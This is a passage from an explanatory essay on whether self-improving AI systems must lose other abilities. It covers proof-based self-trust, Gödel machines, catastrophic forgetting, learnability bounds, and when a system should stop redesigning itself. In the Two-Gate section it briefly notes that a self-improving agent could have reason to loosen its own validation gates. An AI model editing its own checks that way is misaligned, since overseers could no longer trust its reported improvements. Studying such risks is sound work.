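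Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because one calculation settles every decision and no version has to trust a decision it couldn't foresee. They also prove a theorem for agents that choose one action at a time, but it assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Self-trust for a realistic agent remains an open problem.

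Löb's theorem is a poor basis for the confinement claim because it makes self-improvement itself harder. In Chalmers's terms, it would be a structural obstacle that undermines the growth premise. A system that couldn't approve a successor might still learn a lot of chemistry from new data. It would be good at other tasks and poor at self-improvement, the reverse of what the confinement claim describes. Current agents mostly avoid the problem by testing new versions instead of proving things about them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on benchmark scores.

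### Two programs in one

There is also a simple argument that logic can't force confinement. Suppose one program is superb at redesigning itself and another is superb at chemistry. A third program could contain both, along with a short routine that classifies each request and runs the right program. If the redesign program takes up 40 gigabytes, the chemistry program 60, and the routine 1, the combined program takes up 101. After a short delay, it does exactly what the right specialist would have done.

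As a claim about logic, the "cannot" version of the confinement claim is true only if no possible program is good at both tasks. The combined program is a counterexample if each specialist is possible and requests for the two tasks look different.

Although the redesign program is now part of a larger system, it can keep improving its own part and copy the chemistry part unchanged. The copying takes a little time. After ten rounds, the system would have a far better redesign program and the same chemistry program it started with, so nothing forces it to get worse at chemistry.

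The system in this example doesn't get any better at chemistry, though. The argument shows that a strong self-improver *can* be good at chemistry. It doesn't establish Chalmers's tracking premise, because logic seems to allow a self-improver without the chemistry program just as well.

The two-program argument also affects the case for specialized AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses no free lunch, and the interference that can occur when a system learns several tasks, to argue that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry won't match a specialist at folding proteins. But it makes an exception for systems that recreate specialists internally, such as by sending each task to a dedicated submodel. That exception is the same argument in another form, so any remaining case for separate specialists has to rest on the resources a combined system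 would need.

### Finding the second program

The combined system needs a chemistry program from somewhere. If nobody can supply one, it might be able to search for one. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a single algorithm that, given an exact specification of a problem, eventually solves it almost as fast as the best method that provably works. It does three things at once:

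- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs. Whenever one shows that some program solves the problem within some time limit, it adds the program to a list.
- It spends another 10% working out what those time limits are for the particular input it has to deal with.
- It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far. It starts with short runs and keeps doubling their length, switching to a better program whenever it finds one.

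If p is any program that provably solves the problem, and t(x) is a proven limit on its running time for input x, then Hutter's algorithm takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c

steps, where c and d depend on p but not on x. The algorithm doesn't need to know p in advance. For example, if there is a faster way to multiply large matrices that nobody has found, and its correctness and speed have proofs, Hutter's algorithm already comes within about a factor of five of it once the matrices are large enough.

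"Large enough" means enormous here, because the term c is at least of the order of 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits. If the shortest proof takes 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, Hutter's formula gives a bound of more than 10³⁰² steps. Hutter himself calls his bounds "tremendous". The algorithm can remember its progress through the proofs, so it would have to do most of this work only once for each problem, but no physical computer could finish it.

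Hutter also shows that the same algorithm can be about as short as any program that provably solves the problem, so very long programs aren't necessary for speed in the long run. This is consistent with Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be long, because Hutter's algorithm is given a specification of what counts as a correct answer, while Legg's predictors must handle any sequence up to some complexity.

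Hutter says that the theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. "Find a molecule with this property in this simulation" could be well specified, but "negotiate a good contract" isn't. This is a serious limitation, because the result covers only part of what people would want from a broadly capable system. Within that part, one fixed program can in principle handle every problem, and specializing in one of them gains at most a constant factor in the long run.

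*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that applies proof search to self-improvement. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function, which defines what counts as success. It rewrites itself when it proves that making the change now would lead to higher utility than keeping its current code and searching further. Unlike Hutter's algorithm, it can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

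The utility function can be anything someone can state formally. Schmidhuber's examples include finding a short route through a network, settling Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), and keeping a robot supplied with gasoline. A designer could reward chemistry, or chemistry and route-finding together. The machine would then make a change only if it could prove that the change served those tasks, taking into account the time spent on self-improvement.

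Self-improvement is only a means to higher reward for such a machine. Schmidhuber notes that if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its original software, including the proof searcher. It would give up improving itself to do that task better.

A Gödel machine also has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. Legg's theorem suggests that this would include some very powerful predictors, and Löb's theorem probably makes the proof difficult whenever a new version keeps a proof searcher that the old version has to prove reliable. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much with unprovable improvements either, but people often adopt changes on the basis of tests. In any case, the restriction applies to all improvements and doesn't single out those that help with chemistry.

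### What rewriting can't change

No amount of self-revision lets a system solve problems that are uncomputable for it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) considers yes-or-no tasks and an agent with access to a source of information, A. The agent can revise its problem solver, its tests and the part that makes the revisions. If a computer with access to A can carry out every step, then any task that the whole process reliably decides was already computable from A.

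The proof is that one fixed program can simulate the agent step by step, including every change the agent makes to itself, and then give the agent's answer. The fixed program therefore decides every task the agent decides. No program with access to A can decide in general whether programs that use A eventually stop (the halting problem), so self-revision will never produce a method that does.

Any chemistry question that some program can answer falls within this limit, as does any computable part of redesigning an agent. Lu stresses that the result sets no ceiling on practical improvement. For example, an agent could keep adding answers to a stored table and answer more and more questions quickly, while still performing only computable tasks. But a particular agent may not find the program for a computable task.

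Lu also ran small experiments on a fixed class of tasks, in which a learner worked out a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions. The learner could revise the program that chose the questions. After different inputs became common, the revised program let the learner determine the answer with certainty for about 50% of inputs on average during learning, compared with 9% for an unchanged program. A simple greedy method reached 53% with much less computation.

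New information is different from new code. If an agent gets access to a laboratory, Lu's limit applies to what is computable from A and the laboratory's results together. The agent may be unable to answer a chemistry question until an experiment measures the quantity it depends on, and then answer it easily with the same code.

### What logic does rule out

Some pairs of demands conflict by definition. Lu generalizes the earlier example about dates, proving that no rule can be right in two situations that look identical to a system but require different answers. For this to prevent a self-improver from being good at both redesign and chemistry, the same request would have to require one answer as a redesign task and another as a chemistry task. Normally the request makes clear which task it is.

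A few tasks conflict directly with self-improvement. A hospital might require its software to stay exactly as a regulator approved it, and a system that rewrites itself can't meet that requirement. But the system could keep an unmodified copy of the approved version and use that for the hospital's work. The conflict remains only if the requirement covers the whole system, which would amount to a ban on self-improvement.

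Tasks that someone defines against the system are also impossible. These tasks can matter in practice, because a rival with a copy of a trading program and enough computing power could run the copy and bet against each prediction. Random choices might keep the program from losing every time but wouldn't make it good at predicting this rival. The program could still do well against people who don't have a copy.

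The other limits come from program length and running time. Legg's result holds for measures of complexity that include computing time or memory, and the search in Hutter's algorithm would take impossibly long. Even the two-program argument fails if the disk is slightly too small. A 100-gigabyte disk can hold either the 40-gigabyte redesign program or the 60-gigabyte chemistry program, but not the 101-gigabyte combination. Redesign and chemistry then trade off unless the programs can share a gigabyte of code or the system can get a bigger disk.

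## What do limits on memory, data and computing force a system to give up?

The 100-gigabyte disk was a simple case because the two programs were separate. In a neural network, the same weights take part in both redesign and chemistry, so the two tasks compete for them but can also share whatever they have in common. Only measurement can show which effect is larger, and some of the most thorough measurements are of languages.

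### Adding languages to a model

When a model of a given size learns more languages, it tends to get worse at each one. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. To find out how bad it is, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters (another word for weights). They measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts new text. For mixes in which every language has the same amount of text, this formula fits their results well:

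loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, and D the amount of text per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The middle term is the loss from too small a model, and the last term is the loss from too little text.

Because languages compete for parameters, doubling their number makes the middle term about 8% larger (2^0.11 ≈ 1.08). But it also makes the last term about 3% smaller if each language keeps the same amount of text, evidently because text in one language teaches the model something about the others.

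A developer can therefore add languages without making the old ones worse by using a larger model and more text. *ATLAS* (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), a summary of the same study, estimates that doubling the number of languages takes 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the text. The first two rows of the table use the published figures for size and text, and the last extends the same formula from one language to fifty.

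| Languages | Parameters | Total text | Text per language | Computing for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.18 | × 1.66 | 83% of before | × 1.96 |
| × 4 | × 1.4 | × 2.74 | 68% | × 3.8 |
| × 50 | × 2.5 | × 17 | 35% | × 44 |

Suppose a developer has a model for ten languages and wants ten more. Adding a second model of the same size would double both the training computing and the storage. A single model for all twenty languages would need 1.96 times the training computing of the original, only slightly less than two models, but just 1.18 times the storage. Each answer would take about 18% more computing because the model is larger. The storage grows much less than in the disk example, where the sizes of the two programs added up.

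Languages may be a favorable case for sharing parameters, because learning each one means predicting text, and much of that text describes the same world. Redesigning an AI agent and designing a catalyst may have less in common. If so, the number of parameters needed to do both would be closer to the sum of what each task needs alone.

### Which tasks help each other

Pairs of languages differ widely, which the averages don't show. To measure these differences, Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained only on a target language with one trained on an even mix of the target and a second language. If the second language neither helps nor hurts, the mixed model needs twice as much text in total to reach the same loss, and the pair scores 0. If the mixed model needs 2.23 times as much, the pair scores −0.23. They measured some pairs directly, using models with 2 billion parameters, and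 estimated the rest.

Related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Swedish and Norwegian, help each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language in the comparison. Pairs that share a script still interfered with each other on average, with a mean score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't.

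The score for a pair of languages combines competition for parameters with the benefit of shared knowledge, while the formula separates them. That is why the result seems to contradict the formula, in which text in one language helps with the others. At 2 billion parameters, competition seems to be the stronger effect on average.

The help isn't always mutual either. Across all the pairs, how much language A helped language B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A. If the same is true of other tasks, practice at redesign could make a system better at chemistry even if practice at chemistry didn't make it better at redesign. Chalmers's tracking premise requires only that redesign help other abilities.

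In larger models, pairs that interfere with each other do so less, with scores closer to zero, and pairs that help each other help slightly more. Training for longer has much less effect on which pairs help or interfere with each other. A trade-off caused by limited model size should show this pattern.

Another comparison by Longpre and colleagues is more favorable to the confinement claim. They built 2-billion-parameter models for a single language, either from scratch or starting from a model already trained on hundreds of languages. The model with multilingual training was better at first, but the one trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens (fragments of words), depending on the language. The researchers don't explain why, but perhaps the multilingual model never fully frees the space its other languages took up. Similarly, a self-improver with a large training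 budget might get the best redesign ability from a successor trained only on redesign from the start.

### Why new training erases old abilities

So far the tasks have shared one training run, but a self-improver would often learn them one after another, which harms performance on the earlier ones much more. In training, a model produces an answer to an example, and an algorithm measures the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. If all the examples are code, the measured error doesn't include damage to chemistry, so training changes the weights that chemistry relied on in whatever way reduces the error on code. The resulting loss of earlier skills is usually called catastrophic forgetting. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) traces this explanation to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989.

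In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a tiny language model, with 2 million parameters, to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort digits, and finally to add and keep only the last three digits. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on each earlier task collapsed while it learned the next one.

They then repeated the experiment with one change. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model, used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks, and mixed those examples into the training. This method, called replay, eliminated the forgetting. They didn't need to store any of the old training data, because the generated examples were a good enough substitute.

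Replay also worked on a model that people use. Marek and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary training made the model worse on tests of science and general knowledge. Penalizing it for changing its predictions on text it had generated itself prevented almost all of that loss, and it still learned Verilog. Most of the forgetting in this case was therefore a side effect of ordinary training.

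Some forgetting happens because a model has little room left to store new information. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so one with 6 million parameters can hold between 1.5 and 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues trained one small model on 20 tokens of text per parameter and another on 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish, with the same protection against forgetting English. The first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second was nearly full and could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

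Comparing the lightly trained model with the heavily trained one shows whether scores fell as a side effect of training or because of a resource trade-off, which a chart of the scores alone can't show. The heavily trained model was close to the limit of what its size allowed, while the lightly trained one had spare capacity only because it had learned less to begin with.

Bigger models have more spare capacity, and they forgot less than smaller models that had reached the same loss. But companies often train small models for a very long time, on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, because they cost less to run. These are probably the models that most often lose existing abilities when they learn something new.

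### Copying answers and practicing

Developers usually teach a trained model new skills in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, often written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning make a model forget. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. When the two methods reached the same level of new skill, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier abilities. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised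 fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on other tasks.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with larger models. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model and new task | Gain, supervised | Average loss on other tasks, supervised | Gain, reinforcement | Average loss on other tasks, reinforcement |
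|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The reinforcement columns show that general knowledge and the other abilities need not trade off, at least at this size and for gains of this size. The supervised columns alone might well suggest that they do.

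Both groups think the main reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question correctly in one wording 60% of the time, correctly in another wording 20% of the time, and wrongly 20% of the time. Ideally, reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the two wordings in the same proportion, so they rise to 75% and 25%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the second wording pushes that wording toward 100%.

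Both versions are always right by the end, but the second has changed far more. The usual measure of such a change is the KL divergence, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. The divergence from the original model is 0.22 for the first version and 1.61 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong score reaches whichever perfect solution has the lowest divergence from the original model.

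They also found that the divergence predicts forgetting. In a toy task with images of digits, it accounted for 93% of the variation in how much the model forgot, or 96% with the two distributions swapped in the formula. The swapped version accounted for 71% in language models. For the toy task, they also built example answers that changed the model as little as possible. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the training method itself doesn't determine how much a model forgets.

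Chen and colleagues report that the link with divergence doesn't always hold in their experiments. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, examined a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. The version trained with reinforcement learning had higher divergence than the supervised version, but it kept about 68% of the attention heads (units that move information between words) that the original model had used for the task, compared with about 52% for the supervised version. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers another explanation, based on a simplified mathematical model. Example answers carry a style as well as a meaning, and fitting the style can disturb earlier learning even if every example is correct.

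*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting across reinforcement learning methods too, in models that handle both images and text. Its benchmark takes into account how recent and familiar the tasks are, and how much room they leave for adaptation. One possible reason for the forgetting is that a model can only practice answers it already gives some of the time. If a task is very new to it, its behavior may have to change a lot before it gets anything right.

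Many self-improving agents would be closer to the practicing method, because they try things and keep what passes a test. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning also causes little forgetting if the model writes new practice answers at the start of every pass through the data. Writing them only once, before training, wasn't enough. They expect data from the internet or other agents to be riskier for a model that keeps learning. A self-improver that learned mainly by copying a stronger model would therefore forget more.

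### The price of separate modules

A system can also avoid overwriting old skills by storing new ones in different parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several parallel modules, and a small network called a router picks which of them handle each piece of text. As with two separate programs, a system could then train a module for code without changing the module for chemistry.

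*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes a model that gains a module with each new domain, so its total number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of domains, and running it takes more compute. Using fewer modules at a time saves some of that compute, and in the paper's experiments, using four of the five performed nearly as well as using all five. A bigger problem for a self-improving system is that replacing the underlying model currently means retraining every module.

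Separate modules save computing because adding a domain doesn't require retraining on the old ones. Suppose a developer adds ten domains one at a time. If each addition means retraining on every domain so far, the total is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 rounds of domain training. With separate modules, it is 10. But if a self-improving system replaced its underlying model with each addition and had to retrain all its existing modules, the total would again be 55.

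Modules can be much smaller than the model they extend. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems whose modules are low-rank adapters, which store a compact change to a model's weights. A table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million entries. A rank-16 adapter stores a change to that table in about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. With adapters this small, memory alone would rarely force a system to choose between two skills, though such an adapter may not be enough for a very unfamiliar skill.

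Modules don't fully protect old abilities. *MoB* (2025) points out that the router is also a learned network, so it can forget too. After training on a second task, it may stop sending chemistry questions to the chemistry module, leaving the system with intact knowledge that it no longer uses. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* names another weak point in its title, the attention layers, which modules usually share.

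### When growth outruns the evidence

More parameters would reduce both interference and forgetting. But they also let a system score well on its tests by chance, and a self-improving system relies on those scores to decide which changes to keep. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses two ideas from learning theory to prove a theorem about when this becomes a problem.

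The first is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". A class of models is PAC learnable if some method can guarantee that, with enough examples, it will *probably* pick a model whose error rate is *approximately* the lowest in the class. For instance, the guarantee might be a 95% chance of getting within 5 percentage points of the lowest error rate. The number of examples needed can depend on those two figures, but the same number has to work for every possible source of examples.

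The second is the VC dimension, which measures the capacity of a class of models as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If a class can produce any pattern of labels on 100 points, it can fit those points perfectly even when the labels are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model has learned anything.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that labels each number between −1 and 1 plus or minus, using the sign of a polynomial of degree d at that number. With d = 1 the polynomial is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once. It can label any two points in all four ways, but it can't label three points plus, minus, plus, because that takes two crossings. The VC dimension is therefore 2. In general, a polynomial of degree d can take any values at d + 1 points but crosses zero at most d times, so the VC dimension is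 d + 1.

The agent may raise the degree of its polynomial by one whenever this raises its utility. Raising the degree can't worsen the best fit to the examples it already has, because all the simpler polynomials are still available. Suppose it has 100 examples whose labels came from coin tosses. With degree 99 it can fit all of them, but it will still be right only half the time on new examples.

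A standard bound shows how much data it takes to prevent this. With high probability, the gap between a model's error rate on the examples and its true error rate is at most a constant times

√((V + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where V is the VC dimension, m is the number of examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The table takes the constant to be 1 and δ to be 5%.

| Degree | VC dimension | Possible gap with 10,000 examples | Examples needed for a gap of 5 points |
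|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 4 points | about 5,200 |
| 99 | 100 | 10 points | about 41,000 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 32 points | about 400,000 |
| 9,999 | 10,000 | 100 points | about 4 million |

In the last row, the true error rate could be 100% even if the measured rate is zero, so 10,000 examples guarantee nothing about the true rate. When V is large, a tenfold increase in capacity requires about ten times as many examples to keep the gap constant.

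The theorem is about all the models the agent could reach by modifying itself under its own rules. Wang and colleagues combine these into one large class, and prove that

the combined class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is at most some finite number K.

If there is such a K, the bound applies to every model in the combined class at once, so enough examples will identify a nearly best one. If there isn't, then for any number of examples m, the class can label some set of 2m points in every possible way. When the true labels of those points are random, the agent sees at most m of them and can only guess the others, so it gets at least a quarter of all the points wrong on average. Therefore, no number of examples is enough for every problem.

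Limiting the capacity of each version of the agent is not enough. In the polynomial example, the class of models at each degree has a finite VC dimension, but if the degree can rise without limit, the combined class has infinite VC dimension. Changing only the training method does not affect the theorem, because the agent still chooses from the same models.

### What the theorem means in practice

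An agent whose only goal is to fit a fixed set of examples would eventually stop growing. In the coin-toss case it would stop at degree 99 at the latest, because a perfect fit can't improve. To prove that growth can continue without limit, Wang and colleagues assume a utility that also rewards capacity. They add that any rule that permits growth can cross the boundary without such a reward. For example, new data might keep worsening the fit, which would give the agent a reason to keep raising the degree.

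The theorem's guarantee always applies to a system with a fixed amount of memory. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so it can hold at most 2 to the power of 8 billion different models, and a class of that size has a VC dimension of at most 8 billion. But the system may need billions of examples before the guarantee is useful. The practical question is whether capacity grows faster than the supply of examples.

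A system can also lose the guarantee and still learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often do far better than worst-case bounds suggest, because real data has structure that suits them. The theorem also gives no reason to expect self-improvement to fare better than chemistry. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, unreliable test results would hurt self-improvement too. If anything, this undermines Chalmers's growth premise.

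### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule for staying on the safe side. The agent sets some examples aside for validation and accepts a change to itself only if the change passes two gates:

- **Validation gate:** The error rate on the validation examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which a measured error rate could differ from the true one, and τ is the real improvement the agent insists on.
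- **Capacity gate:** The new version must choose its models from a fixed class whose VC dimension is at most K(m), a cap that depends on the number of training examples m.

The 2ε is needed because the old and new measured error rates could be wrong in opposite directions. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1 point, a change has to improve the measured error rate by 5 points, and its true improvement is almost certainly at least 1 point. An agent that starts with a 30% error rate, when the best model in the class has 10%, can therefore accept at most 20 changes. With a VC dimension of only 100, and again taking the constant in the bound to be 1, an ε of 2 points requires more than 250,000 validation examples.

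The proof also depends on assumptions that a real self-improver would often break. All the examples must come independently from one unchanging source, but a system that keeps taking on new problems changes where its examples come from. Someone must fix the class of models and the thresholds before looking at the validation results. Within each class, the agent must find the model that fits its training data best. The proof also requires a way to calculate a valid cap on capacity, which Wang and colleagues regard as an open problem for systems that change several parts of themselves at once.

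The agent must also leave the gates unchanged, or change them only in ways that keep the cap. An agent that could raise its utility by loosening a gate would have a reason to do so. A second gate could protect the first but would itself need protection, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem.

The rule protects only the task that the validation examples represent. If they are all coding problems, the first gate rejects a change that improves chemistry but doesn't affect coding, while both gates could accept one that improves coding and ruins chemistry. A careful self-improver could therefore become narrow even if coding and chemistry don't trade off. Adding chemistry problems to the validation set would help, but a separate chemistry check would be safer, because a large gain in coding could still outweigh a loss in chemistry in the average score.

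### Which limits would ease

More computing would ease the competition for parameters if the system can build a larger successor. The formula for languages implies that ten times the training computing supports almost eleven times as many languages at the same level of performance, if enough text exists in them. A system that can only retrain a network of fixed size can use replay to avoid needless forgetting, but once the network is full, it has to lose some abilities to gain others.

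A larger network has more spare capacity, but the system can use it up by continuing to train. Whether the system then gets worse at chemistry depends on which skills it protects. Replaying old training data takes extra computing in each round, which a growing system could presumably provide.

Data is harder to get more of. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used has about 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 770 million of Swahili. A developer can train on the same Swahili text repeatedly, but each pass teaches the model less. In their formula, repeating a text endlessly helps no more than having 1 + 1/λ times as much text, where λ measures how quickly repetition loses its value. If λ were 0.5, for example, the limit would be three times as much text.

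Extra memory makes the learnability problem worse unless the supply of examples grows with it. A self-improving system can generate new coding problems for itself, but it may still need a laboratory to get new chemistry data, which enlarging its network would not provide.

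## Could a system keep improving itself and never turn to other work?

A self-improving system could have all the memory and data it needs for chemistry and still never do any, because it spends all its time redesigning itself. This resembles Chalmers's manifestation obstacles, which keep systems from using capacities they have. If its makers gave it self-improvement as its only goal, that explains the behavior. The behavior is more puzzling if the system has another goal, such as designing as many new catalysts as possible, and improves itself only as a means to that goal. Such a system has to decide when to stop improving itself and start on the chemistry.

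### The resource balance principle

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, proposes a rule for dividing resources, which he calls the resource balance principle. His example is a body with limited room for a heart and lungs. If a little more room would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the body would work better with a bigger heart and smaller lungs. At the best division, a little extra room would do equal good in either. If U is a system's expected utility and x₁, x₂, … are the resources its parts receive, then

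∂U/∂x₁ = ∂U/∂x₂ = …

for every part that receives anything. A part should get nothing if even its first unit would do less good there than elsewhere.

The rule applies to time as well as space. Suppose one more hour of redesign would eventually lead to three extra catalysts, and one more hour of chemistry would lead to two. The system should then move hours from chemistry to redesign until easy improvements run short and an extra hour of either would lead to the same number of catalysts.

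The principle doesn't favor self-improvement as such, but it does give a system reason to improve itself early. Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a system spends resources on an efficiency gain once and benefits for the rest of its life, so the earlier it makes the change, the better. A rational system would therefore do much of its self-improvement near the start.

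Omohundro also applies the principle to memory. A system should keep a memory in full if it will help with important decisions, compress it if it matters less, and forget it if it matters very little. A system that expected to do no chemistry for a long time might therefore delete what it knew about chemistry to make room for something else. It would then be unable to do chemistry, rather than just choosing not to, until it learned the subject again.

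### A hundred days

A simple model shows how far the preference for early self-improvement can go. A system has 100 days and starts with an ability of 1. Each day of self-improvement multiplies its ability by 1.1, and each day of work produces output equal to its ability. Self-improvement should come first, because it raises the output of every later working day. If the system improves itself for k days and works for the rest, its total output is

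1.1^k × (100 − k).

| Days of self-improvement | Days of work | Final ability | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 117 | 5,870 |
| 80 | 20 | 2,048 | 40,968 |
| 89 | 11 | 4,830 | 53,130 |
| 90 | 10 | 5,313 | 53,130 |
| 95 | 5 | 8,557 | 42,783 |
| 100 | 0 | 13,781 | 0 |

The best plan is to work only on the last 10 or 11 days. With n days left, working on all of them produces n times the system's current ability. One more day of self-improvement would leave n − 1 working days at 1.1 times that ability. The extra day is worth it only if 1.1 × (n − 1) is greater than n, so n must be more than 11.

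This threshold is the same however long the system has in total. With 1,000 days, it would still do other work only on the last 10 or 11, so it would spend about 99% of its time improving itself. The threshold is higher when improvement is slower. At 1% a day, it is 101 days, so a system with 100 days should start other work immediately.

The model gives the system only one ability, so it assumes that self-improvement also makes the system better at chemistry. Without that assumption, a system with catalysts as its goal would have no reason to redesign itself. Choosing to work only on self-improvement is therefore very different from giving up ability at other work. Someone watching the system for the first 89 days would see it do no chemistry, but by then it could do chemistry thousands of times better than at the start.

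### When there is no last day

Now suppose that the system can run forever. If it starts work today, it produces the same amount every day from now on. If it waits until tomorrow, it produces 10% more per day, which makes up for the lost day after 11 days and puts it ahead from then on. Waiting therefore looks better today, and for the same reason it looks better every day after that, so the system never starts and produces nothing.

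In this case, no starting date is best, because a later one is always better, yet starting on any date is better than never starting. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent in an even worse position. The agent can tap a reservoir for utility, but it loses utility by maintaining the reservoir. Because waiting always raises the expected value of tapping the reservoir, an agent that believes it will exist forever never taps it and keeps losing utility.

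In this model, discounting future output either rules out self-improvement from the start or never stops it. Suppose output tomorrow is worth only a fraction d of the same output today. Starting work after k days of self-improvement is then worth (1.1 × d)^k times as much as starting now. If d is 0.9, that number shrinks as k grows, so the system should start work at once. If d is 0.95, the number grows, and postponing work still looks better every day, even though the system values output two weeks away at only about half as much as output today. A constant risk of someone switching the system off has the same effect as discounting, with a 10% daily risk equivalent to a d of 0.9.

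Diminishing returns give a more realistic result. Suppose the first day of self-improvement adds 10%, and each later day adds a tenth less than the day before, so the gains are 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on. A system with 100 days should then improve itself for 20 days and work for 80. A system with no deadline that discounts the value of future work by 1% a day should improve itself for 22 days and then work forever. Some discounting is still necessary, because a system that valued future work as much as present work would put off working for any gain, however small, that eventually made up for the delay.

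A need for income also forces a system to do some other work. Suppose it has to earn 0.5 units a day to pay for its computing. With an ability of 1, it must work half the first day. If the bill stays the same, it needs to work only 5% of the time once its ability reaches 10. If the bill grows in proportion to ability, because a more capable system takes more computing to run, it must work half of every day. In both cases, it has to start out good at something people will pay for, though this need not be chemistry.

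### The procrastination paradox

A system can also put off a task forever when waiting brings no benefit. Yudkowsky (2013) describes how this could happen to a system that trusts its successors, and calls it the procrastination paradox. The example involves a button and an endless series of versions of the system, one for each day. Each version's goal is for the button to be pressed on its own day or any later day, with no preference among them. It presses the button unless it can prove that a later version will. It also trusts the next version, meaning it can prove from its own axioms that whatever the next version proves is true.

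1. Version 1 knows that version 2 follows the same rule. Version 2 will therefore either press the button or prove that a later version will.
2. If version 2 presses the button, version 1 doesn't need to.
3. If version 2 proves that a later version will press it, version 1 trusts the proof and concludes that a later version will.
4. In both cases, version 1 has proved that a later version will press the button, so it leaves the button alone.
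5. Version 2 reasons in the same way about version 3, and so on forever.

No version ever presses the button, although each one has proved that a later version will. The reasoning looks sound at each step, but each version relies on the next, so none of them has to act.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't trust its own axioms in this way, so each version needs slightly different axioms from the next. Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that applies here. If every theory in an infinite series extends ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, then all of them have only "nonstandard models", which means they can be true only of number systems with extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones. In such a number system, some version does press the button, but it does so on a day numbered with one of the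 extra numbers, so nobody counting the days would ever reach it.

The simplest solution is to make the chain of versions finite, though it can be as long as necessary. The last version has no successor to leave the button to, so it presses the button itself. The date doesn't have to be fixed from the start. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* describes a system whose goal can be that something must eventually happen, and which has some time before it must choose a deadline.

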